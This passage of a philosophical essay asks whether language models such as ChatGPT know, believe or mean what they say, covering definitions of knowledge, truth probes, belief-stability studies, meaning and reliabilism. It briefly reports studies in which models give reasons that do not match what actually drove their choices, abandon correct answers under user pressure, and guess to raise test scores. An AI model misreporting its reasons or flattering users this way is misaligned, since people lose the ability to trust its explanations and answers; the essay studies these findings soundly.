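A fairer rule would require the obvious consequences and forbid only the contradictions that a moment's thought would reveal. McCarthy proposed roughly this in 1979. This rule is less precise, because people disagree about what is obvious. But a biologist could pass it, and Llama's result would depend on how it answered the question about exceptions.

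### Justification, virtue and prediction

The other conditions also differ from what the philosophers had in mind, sometimes in ways that change the result.

Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Nozick, which is surprising because he is famous for offering a replacement for it. In 1981 he proposed that a person who knows p would not believe p if it were false. He also denied that someone who knows a thing must know what follows from it. They describe Gettier as challenging Nozick's definition, but Gettier's paper appeared eighteen years before Nozick's theory. The definition is standard regardless of who proposed it, so the misattribution has little effect on the test.

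Their replacement for justification matters more. They suggest that researchers could find a model's rationale by tracing an answer back to the training texts that most influenced it, having the model reason step by step, or having it cite sources. Researchers could also check whether its stated probabilities match how often it is right. But these methods show what an investigator can find out about the model. If someone invented a better tool for inspecting networks, models that had not changed would begin to meet the condition for knowledge.

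The reasons a model writes may also have little to do with why it gave its answer. Thagard points out that ChatGPT can produce the proof that there is no largest integer, but we can't conclude that the proof is why it says so, since all of its training contributes to that statement. Likewise, a model that explains that platypuses are mammals because they feed their young on milk might have called them mammals without that reason. Many people also find their reasons after making up their minds, but the problem is worse for a test that accepts a printed rationale as justification.

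Zagzebski's definition is meant to rule out luck. In one of her examples, a conscientious judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man. Without the judge's knowledge, somebody has swapped the innocent man for the real killer, so the killer goes to prison. The judge's care did not produce this correct result. On this view, knowledge requires reaching the truth *because* one was aiming at it in the right way.

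The version for language models adds that truthfulness must be the only motive. That would rule out a student who learned that platypuses are mammals to pass an exam, though she surely knows it. It is also unclear what would count as a motive in a neural network. Fierro and colleagues call testing this condition an open question, but they mention a partial approach by Biran and colleagues, who excluded facts that a model could get right even when the crucial part of the question was missing. If a model answers "mammal" when the word "platypus" has been removed, it is probably guessing from the form of the question. Passing this check shows that the answer depended on the right words, but it does not show an aim at truth.

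Predictive success is the most practical of the five definitions because it involves only relevant consequences. Some researchers who edit facts inside models already test them this way. After changing a model so that it outputs that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for another team, they check whether it also outputs the right league and country. For platypuses, one could ask the model whether they produce milk and whether they have hair. However, the formal condition includes *probably* knowing p in the true-belief sense, so Llama could meet this definition but not the true-belief one only because of the word "probably" and the choice of questions.

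Relevance can mean relevance to the fact or to some task. If the task counts, a model might know that platypuses are mammals for a pub quiz, where the word "mammal" is enough, but not for a zoo that has to raise a young platypus. Some philosophers would welcome that result. Austin was less interested in prediction than in what people do when they say "I know", which he compared to making a promise.

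### Williamson's view of knowledge

The translation is least accurate for Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford. Liu, Wen and Ren (2026), in *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, name "knowledge first" as one of his three major contributions. Most philosophers had tried to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson (2000) argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right. It is also factive, which means that a person can know only what is true. Perceiving and remembering that something is so are factive as well. A keeper can believe that a platypus laid an egg last week when it didn't, but she can't remember that it did.

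Williamson holds that knowing is the most general factive mental state, as Li (2021) summarises the theory, so anyone who sees or remembers that the platypus has laid an egg thereby knows that it has. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* explains that Williamson takes the long failure to define knowledge as belief plus something else as evidence that belief is not a component of knowledge. According to *Williamson on Defining Knowledge* (2020), he still offers his own definition, but it is not a traditional list of conditions.

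Fierro and colleagues call his view "relativist", meaning that the truth of p depends on the agent. They translate it into a "knowledge bank", a store inside the model from which someone could read off what the model knows. On the most extreme reading, the model is its own bank and knows whatever it outputs. They reject this reading because it equates saying something with knowing it. They are more interested in the possibility that a network keeps what it knows in a separate component, though they knew of nobody who had found one.

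Neither reading fits Williamson's account of knowledge, because a bank can contain falsehoods and no one can know a falsehood. If Llama's bank included the false sentence "No mammal lays eggs", Williamson would not say that Llama knew it.

The location of the bank causes another difficulty. For Williamson, whether someone knows something depends partly on the world outside her. Suppose two keepers look into different ponds, and one sees a platypus while the other sees a perfect mechanical copy. Neither could tell the difference, but only the first knows that she is looking at a platypus. Li notes that in cases like this Williamson considers the two to be in different mental states.

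The same goes for a language model. When the first platypus skin reached Britain in the 1790s, some naturalists suspected a hoax. Suppose they had been right, but the hoax had fooled everyone else and textbooks had described an egg-laying mammal. A model trained on those books could have had exactly the same parameters as Llama. It would not know that platypuses lay eggs, because platypuses would not exist. Examining a model's parameters alone could therefore never show that it knows something, however well researchers understood them.

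This view helps the case for ChatGPT in one way, because we can ask whether it knows something without first proving that it has a belief and a justification. Cappelen and Dever argue in the same order, from correct answers to knowledge and only then to belief. But if knowing is a state of mind, something without a mind knows nothing, however accurate its answers are. Calling the model's stored information "memory" doesn't help, because it is just as disputed whether the model remembers anything in the relevant sense.

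Even the claim that knowledge requires belief is open to challenge. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) examines two objections to Williamson's theory. Some critics look for factive mental states that are not cases of knowing. Others argue that some states Williamson counts as knowing don't involve belief. If the second group were right, evidence that ChatGPT has no beliefs would not be enough to show that it knows nothing.

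### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people on whether language models know things now and whether they could in theory. Of the respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists, and most of the rest said they were neither.

| | Know now: yes | Know now: no | Could in theory: yes | Could in theory: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
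| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 24% | 33% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 55% | 21% |

In both groups, 35% gave neither answer to the question about current models. The philosophers were much more doubtful than the computer scientists, but only a third of the philosophers ruled out knowledge in language models in principle. So some of those who said no in 2024 were objecting to the models available then, and may have changed their minds since.

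The percentages come from small samples of about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so 11% of the philosophers is six people, and the computer scientists' 34% and 31% differ by one person. The 23-point gap between the professions is harder to attribute to chance. But people who answer a survey about knowledge in language models may have stronger opinions than colleagues who ignore it, and some who consider themselves philosophers may work on ethics or Hegel rather than on knowledge.

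The two groups also preferred different definitions, and Fierro and colleagues think this is the likely source of the disagreement. They may be right, but people's views about machines could also influence which definition they prefer. Someone who already feels sure that machines know nothing has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes them.

### Thagard's alternative

Thagard avoids strict conditions because psychologists have found that people's concepts rarely work like definitions. With the concept of a car, for instance, a Volkswagen is a standard example, four wheels are a typical feature, and calling something a car explains why it has a steering wheel.

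For knowledge, Thagard's standard examples include the taste of milk, the fact that cows make milk, the theory that they evolved by natural selection, 2 + 2 = 4, and knowing how to milk one. He lists four typical features:

- mental representations, which may be beliefs, images or rules that nobody has put into words
- approximate correspondence to the world
- justification through reliable perception and coherence
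- social influences, including what other people tell us

We also use the concept of knowledge to explain things. Saying that someone knows about cows helps to explain why she is right about them and deals with them successfully, and her reliable dealings with the world explain her knowledge.

Thagard then compares ChatGPT with this description. It has no senses, though it can take in image and sound files. He counts its inputs, internal states and outputs as representations because they stand for things much as patterns of firing in a brain do. He thinks they can match the world, and prefers to judge how closely they match it rather than call them simply true or false. On this approach, "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a very good approximation, and Llama's remark would count only slightly against it.

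He worries most about justification, because it depends on how often ChatGPT is wrong. He calls ChatGPT only "somewhat social" because it learns from texts that people wrote and from people who rate its answers, but not from its conversations with users. He says that ChatGPT's knowing a lot would explain why it answers so many questions well. He admits that the other half of the explanation, how its knowledge arises from contact with the world, is still conjecture, because that contact comes through the people who wrote the training texts.

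In a January 2026 draft for *Boom or Doom?*, Thagard concludes that ChatGPT is "at least somewhat capable of knowledge" and that epistemology should accept a new kind of knower. The publisher's Australian listing gives 16 February 2027 as the book's publication date.

Thagard's approach handles the platypus better than the formal definitions do, since one awkward sentence can't outweigh everything else. But it doesn't say how many features are enough, or which matter most. A phone has several of the listed features. It represents its position, usually gets it right, and does so by a reliable process, and "it knows where it is" explains why the map is correct. Thagard could reply that the phone is at the very edge of the concept, because it has one narrow kind of information and ChatGPT has an enormous range. That is reasonable, but it makes knowledge a matter of degree, and people can still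 disagree about where the word stops being appropriate.

Thagard uses the sentence "ChatGPT knows biology" and says that we are getting closer to being able to say such things. He means that the newest version has a network whose parameters enable it to answer countless biology questions well. A sceptic like Shanahan could accept that explanation and still refuse to say "knows". Thagard also expects the arrival of such machines to change the concept of knowledge. If the concept does change, the sentence may become true only in an extended sense of "knows".

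## Does the model believe what it says?

Most accounts of knowledge require belief, which Fierro and colleagues equated with high confidence. But Millière and Buckner report that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's confidence. One can ask the model how sure it is, but its reply comes from the same random sampling of tokens as everything else it writes. One can repeat a question a hundred times and count the answers, but the count depends on settings that the user can change. One can also look up the probability of the token "Yes", but that only measures how likely the word is to come next, which is different from confidence that a claim is true.

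Whether ChatGPT has any beliefs to measure depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main theories, and the case that ChatGPT has beliefs is stronger under some than others.

### Three theories of belief

On a representational theory, a person believes that platypuses lay eggs if she has an internal state with that content and the state guides what she says and does. It must also be possible for the state to misrepresent the world. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the response meant whatever triggered it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never make a mistake. The usual solution is to say that the response has the function of detecting flies, because natural selection preserved it for doing that, so a response to a bee is an error.

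Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that although a language model has no evolutionary history, posttraining can give its internal states the function of representing the world, because people reward answers for being factually accurate. On this theory, ChatGPT believes that platypuses lay eggs if some state in the network has the function of carrying that information and leads the model to answer "Yes" when asked whether they do. Finding out whether there is such a state requires examining the network's internal workings.

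Dispositional theories make that unnecessary. Eric Schwitzgebel, an American philosopher, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer typically would, whatever mechanism is responsible. A person who believes that platypuses lay eggs will say so when asked, conclude that a breeding burrow may have eggs in it, and feel surprised if a zoo announces a live platypus birth. ChatGPT could have the first two dispositions, but the third is a disposition to have an experience, and it is doubtful whether ChatGPT has any experiences. Schwitzgebel has suggested writing "believes*" for a state that includes the outward dispositions and leaves experience open, though he expects that people will soon drop the asterisk.

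Interpretationists, including Dennett with his intentional stance, look for the best overall reading of a system's behaviour. They assign beliefs and desires together, so an interpreter who takes ChatGPT to believe that platypuses lay eggs also takes it to want to give a helpful answer. When a user asks ChatGPT to play a Victorian naturalist who insists that the eggs are a hoax, it denies that platypuses lay eggs. A dispositionalist has to explain why this denial doesn't count against the belief, while an interpretationist can say that ChatGPT still believes that platypuses lay eggs but wants to stay in character.

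A parrot that has learned to say "Platypuses lay eggs" doesn't believe it on any of these theories. ChatGPT comes much closer to believing it on the second and third theories, because it uses the fact in so many different conversations. Applying the representational theory requires evidence about the network. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein have reviewed that evidence and think it gives good reason to say that language models represent things. They hesitate to call the representations beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt.

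### What a truth probe finds

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like.

- Accuracy: the state should track the truth, at least on subjects where the model has had a chance to learn it.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Platypuses lay eggs" as true, it should mark "Platypuses do not lay eggs" as false.
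- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work for platypuses, capital cities and chemistry alike.
- Use: the model should actually rely on the state when it produces its answers.

Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's internal activity. To build a truth probe, they feed the model many simple statements that they have labelled true or false, and record the vector *h* that each statement produces at some layer. In the simplest kind of probe they then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

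P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Imagine a toy network whose vectors contain only two numbers. "Platypuses lay eggs" produces h = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe has settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the probe returns 0.88. The model itself stays the same throughout. What matters is how well the probe does on statements that it did not see in training.

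Probes of this kind can often distinguish true statements from false ones, which is some evidence of accuracy. But the researchers supply the labels, so the probe learns to detect whatever in the network correlates with truth, which may differ from belief because beliefs can be false. If a model wrongly believed that echidnas bear live young, a good belief probe should detect that belief, but training on correct labels pushes it towards classifying the statement as false.

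Coherence has been a bigger problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, where the probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned something that only correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those on Wikipedia. The result also counts against uniformity, since a method that fails on negations is unlikely to work for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that existing methods did not meet their standard.

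A network may contain information that it never uses, so a probe alone can't show that the model uses what the probe detects. To test this, researchers have to interfere with the network. They can push its activity in the direction that the probe classifies as "false" and see whether the model starts to answer "No". This approach has worked for grammar. When researchers erased the information about whether a subject was singular or plural, models became worse at choosing the matching verb.

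### Beliefs under pressure

In a newer study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used a better probe and examined how well beliefs survive alongside one another. They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, which they read as belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, so a statement the model has no view on doesn't have to count as believed or disbelieved.

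Their starting point is that two beliefs can be equally strong and yet unequally secure. A model may give the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They measure this by taking every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve and checking whether the belief *P* survives when one adds *x*. The stability of P is

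γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where *t* is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classes as beliefs. If there are 200 other statements and P stays above the threshold with 150 of them, γ is 0.75. To estimate Pr(P given x), they give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P" and probe the result.

Median stability across the models was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what drugs treat, the closest of the three to biology. A belief's strength alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among equally strong beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So a measurement inside the network helped predict which answers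 would shift, as we would expect if the probe had found something like beliefs.

They also found that the measured probabilities were nearly coherent. Few were exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. This looks much better than the earlier failure with negations. However, they trained the probe for conditional sentences on labels from the same three-valued logic that they used to check coherence, so some of the coherence may come from the probe. They also set the threshold separately for each model and subject, so uniformity remains an open question. The same statements tended to be fragile across different models, which could be due to the statements or the method of measurement.

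Earlier experiments had shown that models change their factual answers when a user rephrases a question, disagrees, or keeps pressing. The models may still have believed their original answers. A student who says that platypuses lay eggs and gives in when the lecturer frowns, for example, may have believed it until then, or may still believe it and only want to avoid an argument. The second explanation is somewhat plausible for chatbots, since developers train them partly on what users like to hear.

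If the student really changes her mind, she will give the new answer tomorrow. A user who talks ChatGPT out of its correct answer about the eggs changes the text of one conversation but not the model's parameters, so a new conversation with no record of the old one will begin with the right answer again. Perhaps the model has a stable belief and the character in that conversation has lost it. Anyone applying a dispositional theory would have to say which of the two they mean.

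### Do its beliefs guide what it does?

People act on their beliefs. For example, a keeper who believes that platypuses lay eggs gives them a burrow and nesting material. A chatbot mostly acts by producing text, but it can recommend one option over another, and researchers can compare its choices with the reasons it gives.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave language models invented choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four features, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. No option was better on everything, so the model had to trade one feature against another. It chose an option and named the feature that mattered most. They tested four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, each with and without extended reasoning.

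From 400 training problems for each subject, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses option A, each *d* is A's lead over B on one feature, and each β is that feature's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and A is one step better on efficacy but two steps worse on safety. If the other features are tied and β₀ is zero, the sum is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the model will probably choose B because B is safer.

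On new problems, these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so the choices followed a pattern. But the feature a model named as decisive matched the one the weights picked out only 61% of the time. Agreement ranged from 37% (GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, on software) to 85% (GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning, on policy). Naming one of the four features at random would produce a match about a quarter of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, models named it as decisive in only 0.3% of answers, so they weren't just repeating whatever was on the list. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the estimated weights, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices.

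Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief". The models behave as if they had priorities, but can only partly report them. A dispositionalist might accept this as belief, since people are often mistaken about why they chose something. But the experiment was about priorities, and believing that safety matters more than durability is rather different from believing that platypuses lay eggs.

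Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, makes the much stronger claim that chatbots' knowledge of facts and rules is never the basis of their conduct. He accepts that they have knowledge in the sense in which a book contains it. His main example is chess. A chatbot can state the rules perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs get wrong, yet after playing fairly well it suddenly makes an illegal move. Broersen thinks this happens because it learned to state the rules from texts about them and to play from records of games, and nothing connects the two. The same could happen in biology. A chatbot might explain correctly that platypuses have no nipples and that their young lap milk from patches of skin, and then write a children's story in which a baby platypus sucks at a teat.

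Broersen thinks the same disconnect lies behind hallucinations, because the content of what a chatbot has said places no limit on what it says next. He doesn't expect more training to help. To show this, he imagines books that state the rules of chess wrongly but describe games played by the correct ones. A model trained on these books would recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, without any sign of conflict. So when a real chatbot's statements and conduct agree, he says, it is because the people who wrote its training texts acted on what they knew, not because one causes the other in the chatbot.

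The thought experiment shows that training on text doesn't guarantee a connection, but it doesn't rule one out. Because ordinary texts are mostly consistent, a network might predict them better if it used the same internal state to describe a rule and to apply it than if it learned the rule twice. Researchers can test whether real networks do this by changing the state and watching both kinds of output, which would test Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. Broersen's "never" also seems too strong for a model that writes out the rules before it moves. Those words become part of the network's input, so they can affect the move, though perhaps not reliably. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the written steps of a reasoning model can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct.

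### Do the words mean anything?

All of this assumes that when ChatGPT outputs "Platypuses lay eggs", it has at least made a statement about platypuses. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that it hasn't, because words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models can't have those intentions.

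For the first premise, they describe a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. On that reading the sentence is true, yet most people would judge that what Sita said is false. So her intention helped determine what she said, even though nobody else could have guessed it.

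Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point from ambiguous words like "bat" to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to tie it to one of them. They don't assume that speakers think about this. Sita has two concepts that she would express with "bat", and it is enough that one of them rather than the other led her to speak.

They say that nothing comparable happens in a language model. The software splits text into tokens based on how often strings of letters occur, not on what they mean. The string "bat" gets the same vector for the animal as for the sports equipment, and the network calculates with vectors that could just as well stand for stretches of protein. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot replies that a bat can, there is, on their view, no fact about which kind of bat it means. The user supplies the sensible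 meaning, as a walker on a beach might read a sentence into an ant's trail. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn from it.

The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems used one fixed vector for "bank", whether the text was about rivers or money. In a transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, attention prevents this. By the later layers, "bat" in a reply about mammals has a different vector from "bat" in a cricket report, and the difference affects which words come next. These two vectors are at least a little like Sita's two concepts.

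Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that two vectors can differ without being about anything. They imagine English*, a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* would have the same parameters as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns and not to meaning. But people who think that meaning depends on a speaker's community can accept the example and say that the first model writes English* and the second writes English, because each learned its words from a different community.

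Grindrod develops a view of this kind. He agrees that language models probably don't have thoughts with content of their own, but he thinks it doesn't follow that their words are meaningless, because words belong to a public language that existed before any particular speaker. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished two roles in the use of a name. Suppose a zoo has a platypus called Matilda. The keepers who know her maintain the connection between the name and the animal, and newspaper readers who have never seen her can talk about her by relying on the keepers. A language model could use the name as the readers do, but it couldn't take the keepers' role.

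The main objection to borrowing meaning in this way comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. To borrow a name, a speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from, and it isn't clear that a model can intend this. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design takes the place of this intention, since developers build it to keep using words as they are used in its training texts. Jessica Pepp thinks borrowing doesn't require this intention and that mechanical repetition can be enough.

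*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to design, but disagrees with Koch about how design gives a model's answers meaning. It argues that a model treats its training texts only as data about sequences of words, so it doesn't inherit what the names in them refer to. On this view, its answers have meaning because its designers meant it to give true answers to questions. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it has no intentions. The designers needn't have thought of platypuses for the model's answers to refer to them. A bank's computer can send messages to two customers called Samuel, and each message refers to the right one without any employee having him in mind.

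These replies make it plausible that ChatGPT's sentence is about platypuses and is true, but they don't show that ChatGPT believes it. The thermostat's display is meaningful too, and few people besides McCarthy would say the thermostat believes what it displays.

### Does it matter to ChatGPT whether it is right?

Someone can also utter a meaningful sentence without caring whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit and distinguished it from lying. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that looks human-written, so it is indifferent to truth even when its answers are correct. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something has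 gone wrong, when the same process produces both false and true answers.

If this is right, it is a problem for the claim that the model has beliefs. Someone who believes that platypuses lay eggs would normally give up the belief if they learned it was false. A state that only makes certain words likely doesn't seem to depend on the facts in that way.

Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT does aim at truth and that it got this aim from training. They compare training to natural selection, because parameter settings that score well survive into the next round and those that score badly fade. The settings are tested on texts by millions of people who were mostly trying to say true things. Cappelen and Dever think this is enough to make the finished network aim at truth, although nobody designed its parameters one by one. As for ChatGPT's false statements, they point out that people still aim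 at truth even though they are often biased and careless.

But pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. The network is rewarded for predicting "sand" when the text repeats the myth that ostriches bury their heads in the sand, and for predicting false sentences in novels and advertisements. Pretraining therefore selects for resemblance to the training text, which yields truth only as far as the text is true. Mollo and Millière's argument from posttraining is stronger, because there people do reward answers for being accurate. Even so, people can reward only what seems accurate to them, so the aim may be closer to what well-informed people accept than to truth, though the two coincide on facts such as that platypuses lay eggs.

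Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept that ChatGPT has such an aim. A heart pumps blood without caring about it, and ChatGPT might track the truth in the same way. Whether this indifference rules out belief depends on the theory of belief. A representational theory requires only an internal state with the right function and effects. Others, including Broersen, think believing also involves taking responsibility for a claim. He describes believing as committing oneself to something despite uncertainty, and finds it hard to see how a language model could do that.

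Besides, bullshit is a fault in how someone speaks, and a bullshitter can still know things. A student who bluffs her way through a zoology exam writes whatever sounds good. If she is asked whether platypuses lay eggs, she may still give an answer she has known since primary school.

### Knowing without believing

Broersen says that chatbots have knowledge but finds it hard to see how they could have beliefs. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, but some philosophers have argued that people sometimes know things they don't believe.

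In 1966 the British philosopher Colin Radford described a French Canadian called Jean, who insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, Jean thinks he is guessing, but he gets several dates right, including 1603 for the death of Elizabeth I. He once had to learn some of these dates and has forgotten that he did. Radford judged that Jean knew when Elizabeth died but didn't believe that it was in 1603, because he had no confidence in his answer.

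Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested whether other people share this judgment. In "Knowing That P Without Believing That P" (2013), they gave participants five stories. In one, a version of Radford's, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and gone over the date of Elizabeth's death many times. With almost no time left, she panics and her mind goes blank. She writes "1603", feeling that it is a guess. Most participants said that Kate knew the date, and far fewer said that she believed it. In the other stories too, more participants ascribed knowledge than belief.

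David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that Kate does believe it. On their view she has a standing belief, like the beliefs people keep while asleep, and panic stops her from using it. They argue that the participants who denied that she believed it were thinking of what was on her mind at that moment. If Rose and Schaffer are right, the story isn't a case of knowledge without belief.

Either interpretation lends a little support to the claim that ChatGPT knows things. If Kate believes the date because she has retained it and would normally produce it, then this kind of belief doesn't require a feeling of conviction, and ChatGPT may have it too. If she doesn't believe the date, then it is possible to know something without believing it. But Kate and Jean have many other beliefs, so their examples don't show that something with no beliefs at all could know anything.

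Radford explained that Jean knows the date because he learned it and has not forgotten it. Developers can point out that the network was trained on many texts about platypuses and still gives the right answer. A sceptic will say that the network learned which words go together, whereas Jean learned when people died by memorising dates.

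## Are its correct answers justified, or only lucky?

Jean got the date of Elizabeth's death right because he had once learned it, although he could not have told his friend so. Philosophers disagree about whether that history is enough to justify a belief. Internalists say that a justified person must be able to give reasons, at least after some reflection. Externalists say that the belief only needs to have come about in the right way, even if the person has no idea how. ChatGPT seems to do well by the internalist standard, since it will give reasons for almost anything it says, but these may not be why it says it. Externalists would judge ChatGPT by how its answers come about and how often they are true.

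The best-known externalist theory is Goldman's reliabilism. In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), he argued for it by observing that the belief-forming methods we criticise, such as wishful thinking, mostly lead to error, while those we approve of, such as good memory, mostly lead to truth. Even perfect reasoning can reach false conclusions from false beliefs, so Goldman required reasoning to be only *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when it starts from true beliefs. He also required those starting beliefs to be justified.

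### From the burrow to the answer

Training resembles reasoning in this respect, because what a model learns depends on whether its texts were right. In 1884 the zoologist William Caldwell obtained a platypus in Queensland that had laid one egg and was about to lay another. If platypuses bore live young, he would have reported something different. Other zoologists examined more specimens, textbook authors repeated the finding, and websites repeated the textbooks. Most of these later writers had never seen a platypus egg and relied on someone who had.

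Pretraining then adjusts the network towards what the texts usually say, and no step in it checks a sentence against the animals it describes. Thagard points out that the network cannot judge its sources. In 2024 Google's AI search told people to eat rocks, presumably because of a joke on the satirical site The Onion. He still suspects that ChatGPT's correct answers are not just luck. If one document says that Toronto is the capital of Canada, the many that say Ottawa will override it, and training may build a coherent picture of a subject that stray errors don't fit. He offers this as something for researchers to investigate.

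The majority view in a set of texts is a good guide when mistakes are rare and independent, but a poor one when writers copy the same mistake from each other. For much of the twentieth century, textbooks printed a map of the tongue with sweetness at the tip and bitterness at the back, based on a misreading of a 1901 German study. A model trained only on those textbooks would have reproduced the map, however many of them there were. Posttraining corrects some errors of this kind, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions common misconceptions and conspiracy theories as examples. It can do so only where the people who choose and rate the answers are better informed than the people who wrote the texts.

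So the process is conditionally reliable at best. For platypus eggs the condition holds, because the texts go back to people who looked.

### Reliable at what?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 biology questions (the figures are invented). It correctly answers 98% of the 900 textbook questions and 60% of the 100 obscure ones, which gives 882 + 60 = 942 correct answers, or 94.2%. If it declined the obscure questions, it would give only 882 correct answers, but 98% of its answers would be correct.

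| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 942 | 58 | 0 | 94.2% |
| Declines the obscure questions | 882 | 18 | 100 | 98% |

The model's answer that platypuses lay eggs comes from a process that is right 94.2% of the time if we count all its answers, and 98% of the time if we count only its answers to textbook questions. We could also count only its answers about Australian animals, or only those in English, and each class has its own success rate. The narrowest class contains only this answer, so its rate is 100%. The difficulty of choosing which class to use is called the generality problem. Goldman was aware of it in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists have no principled way to solve it. It affects people too, since a birdwatcher's eyesight may be excellent at ten metres and useless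 at three hundred.

One possible answer is to group beliefs by the mechanism that produced them. If a network uses one process to recall facts that its training texts often repeat and another to fill gaps, the errors of the second don't count against the first. Researchers would have to look inside networks to find out whether they have separate processes like these.

Thagard's threshold has the same problem. He suggests that 3% falsehoods is "pretty good" while 20% is too many. The invented model's overall error rate of 5.8% falls between the two, but it combines a 2% rate on textbook questions, which easily meets his standard, with a 40% rate on obscure ones, which falls far short. The estimates Thagard cites for ChatGPT cover much the same range, from about 3% to OpenAI's own 5–20%, and a single figure like these means little unless we know which questions were asked.

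He partly allows for this. A politician who says thousands of false things about politics, he argues, can still know plenty about his family and his travels. He finds it harder to draw such a boundary for ChatGPT, but lists some weak areas, including cutting-edge research, current events and obscure interests. On that basis, one could say that ChatGPT knows that platypuses lay eggs but doesn't know what a laboratory found last month, even when it is right about both.

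### Why models guess

The split between textbook and obscure questions has a mathematical basis. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. They imagine using the model to sort statements, half of them true and half of them random errors, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain small probability. They then prove that, roughly,

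error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore make errors at least about 20% of the time when it writes. The exact formula subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are many more possible errors than truths and when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

Telling correct answers from errors is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, and hard where there is none. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts, and 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the correct one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes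 about capital cities, which the texts mention repeatedly. By analogy, a model should be more reliable on whether platypuses lay eggs than on the day somebody collected a particular museum specimen.

This result applies to pretrained models. Posttraining could teach a model to say "I don't know", and a program that answered a fixed list of questions and declined all others would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of the tests developers use to judge them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On such a test, the invented model scores 942 if it answers everything and 882 if it declines the obscure questions.

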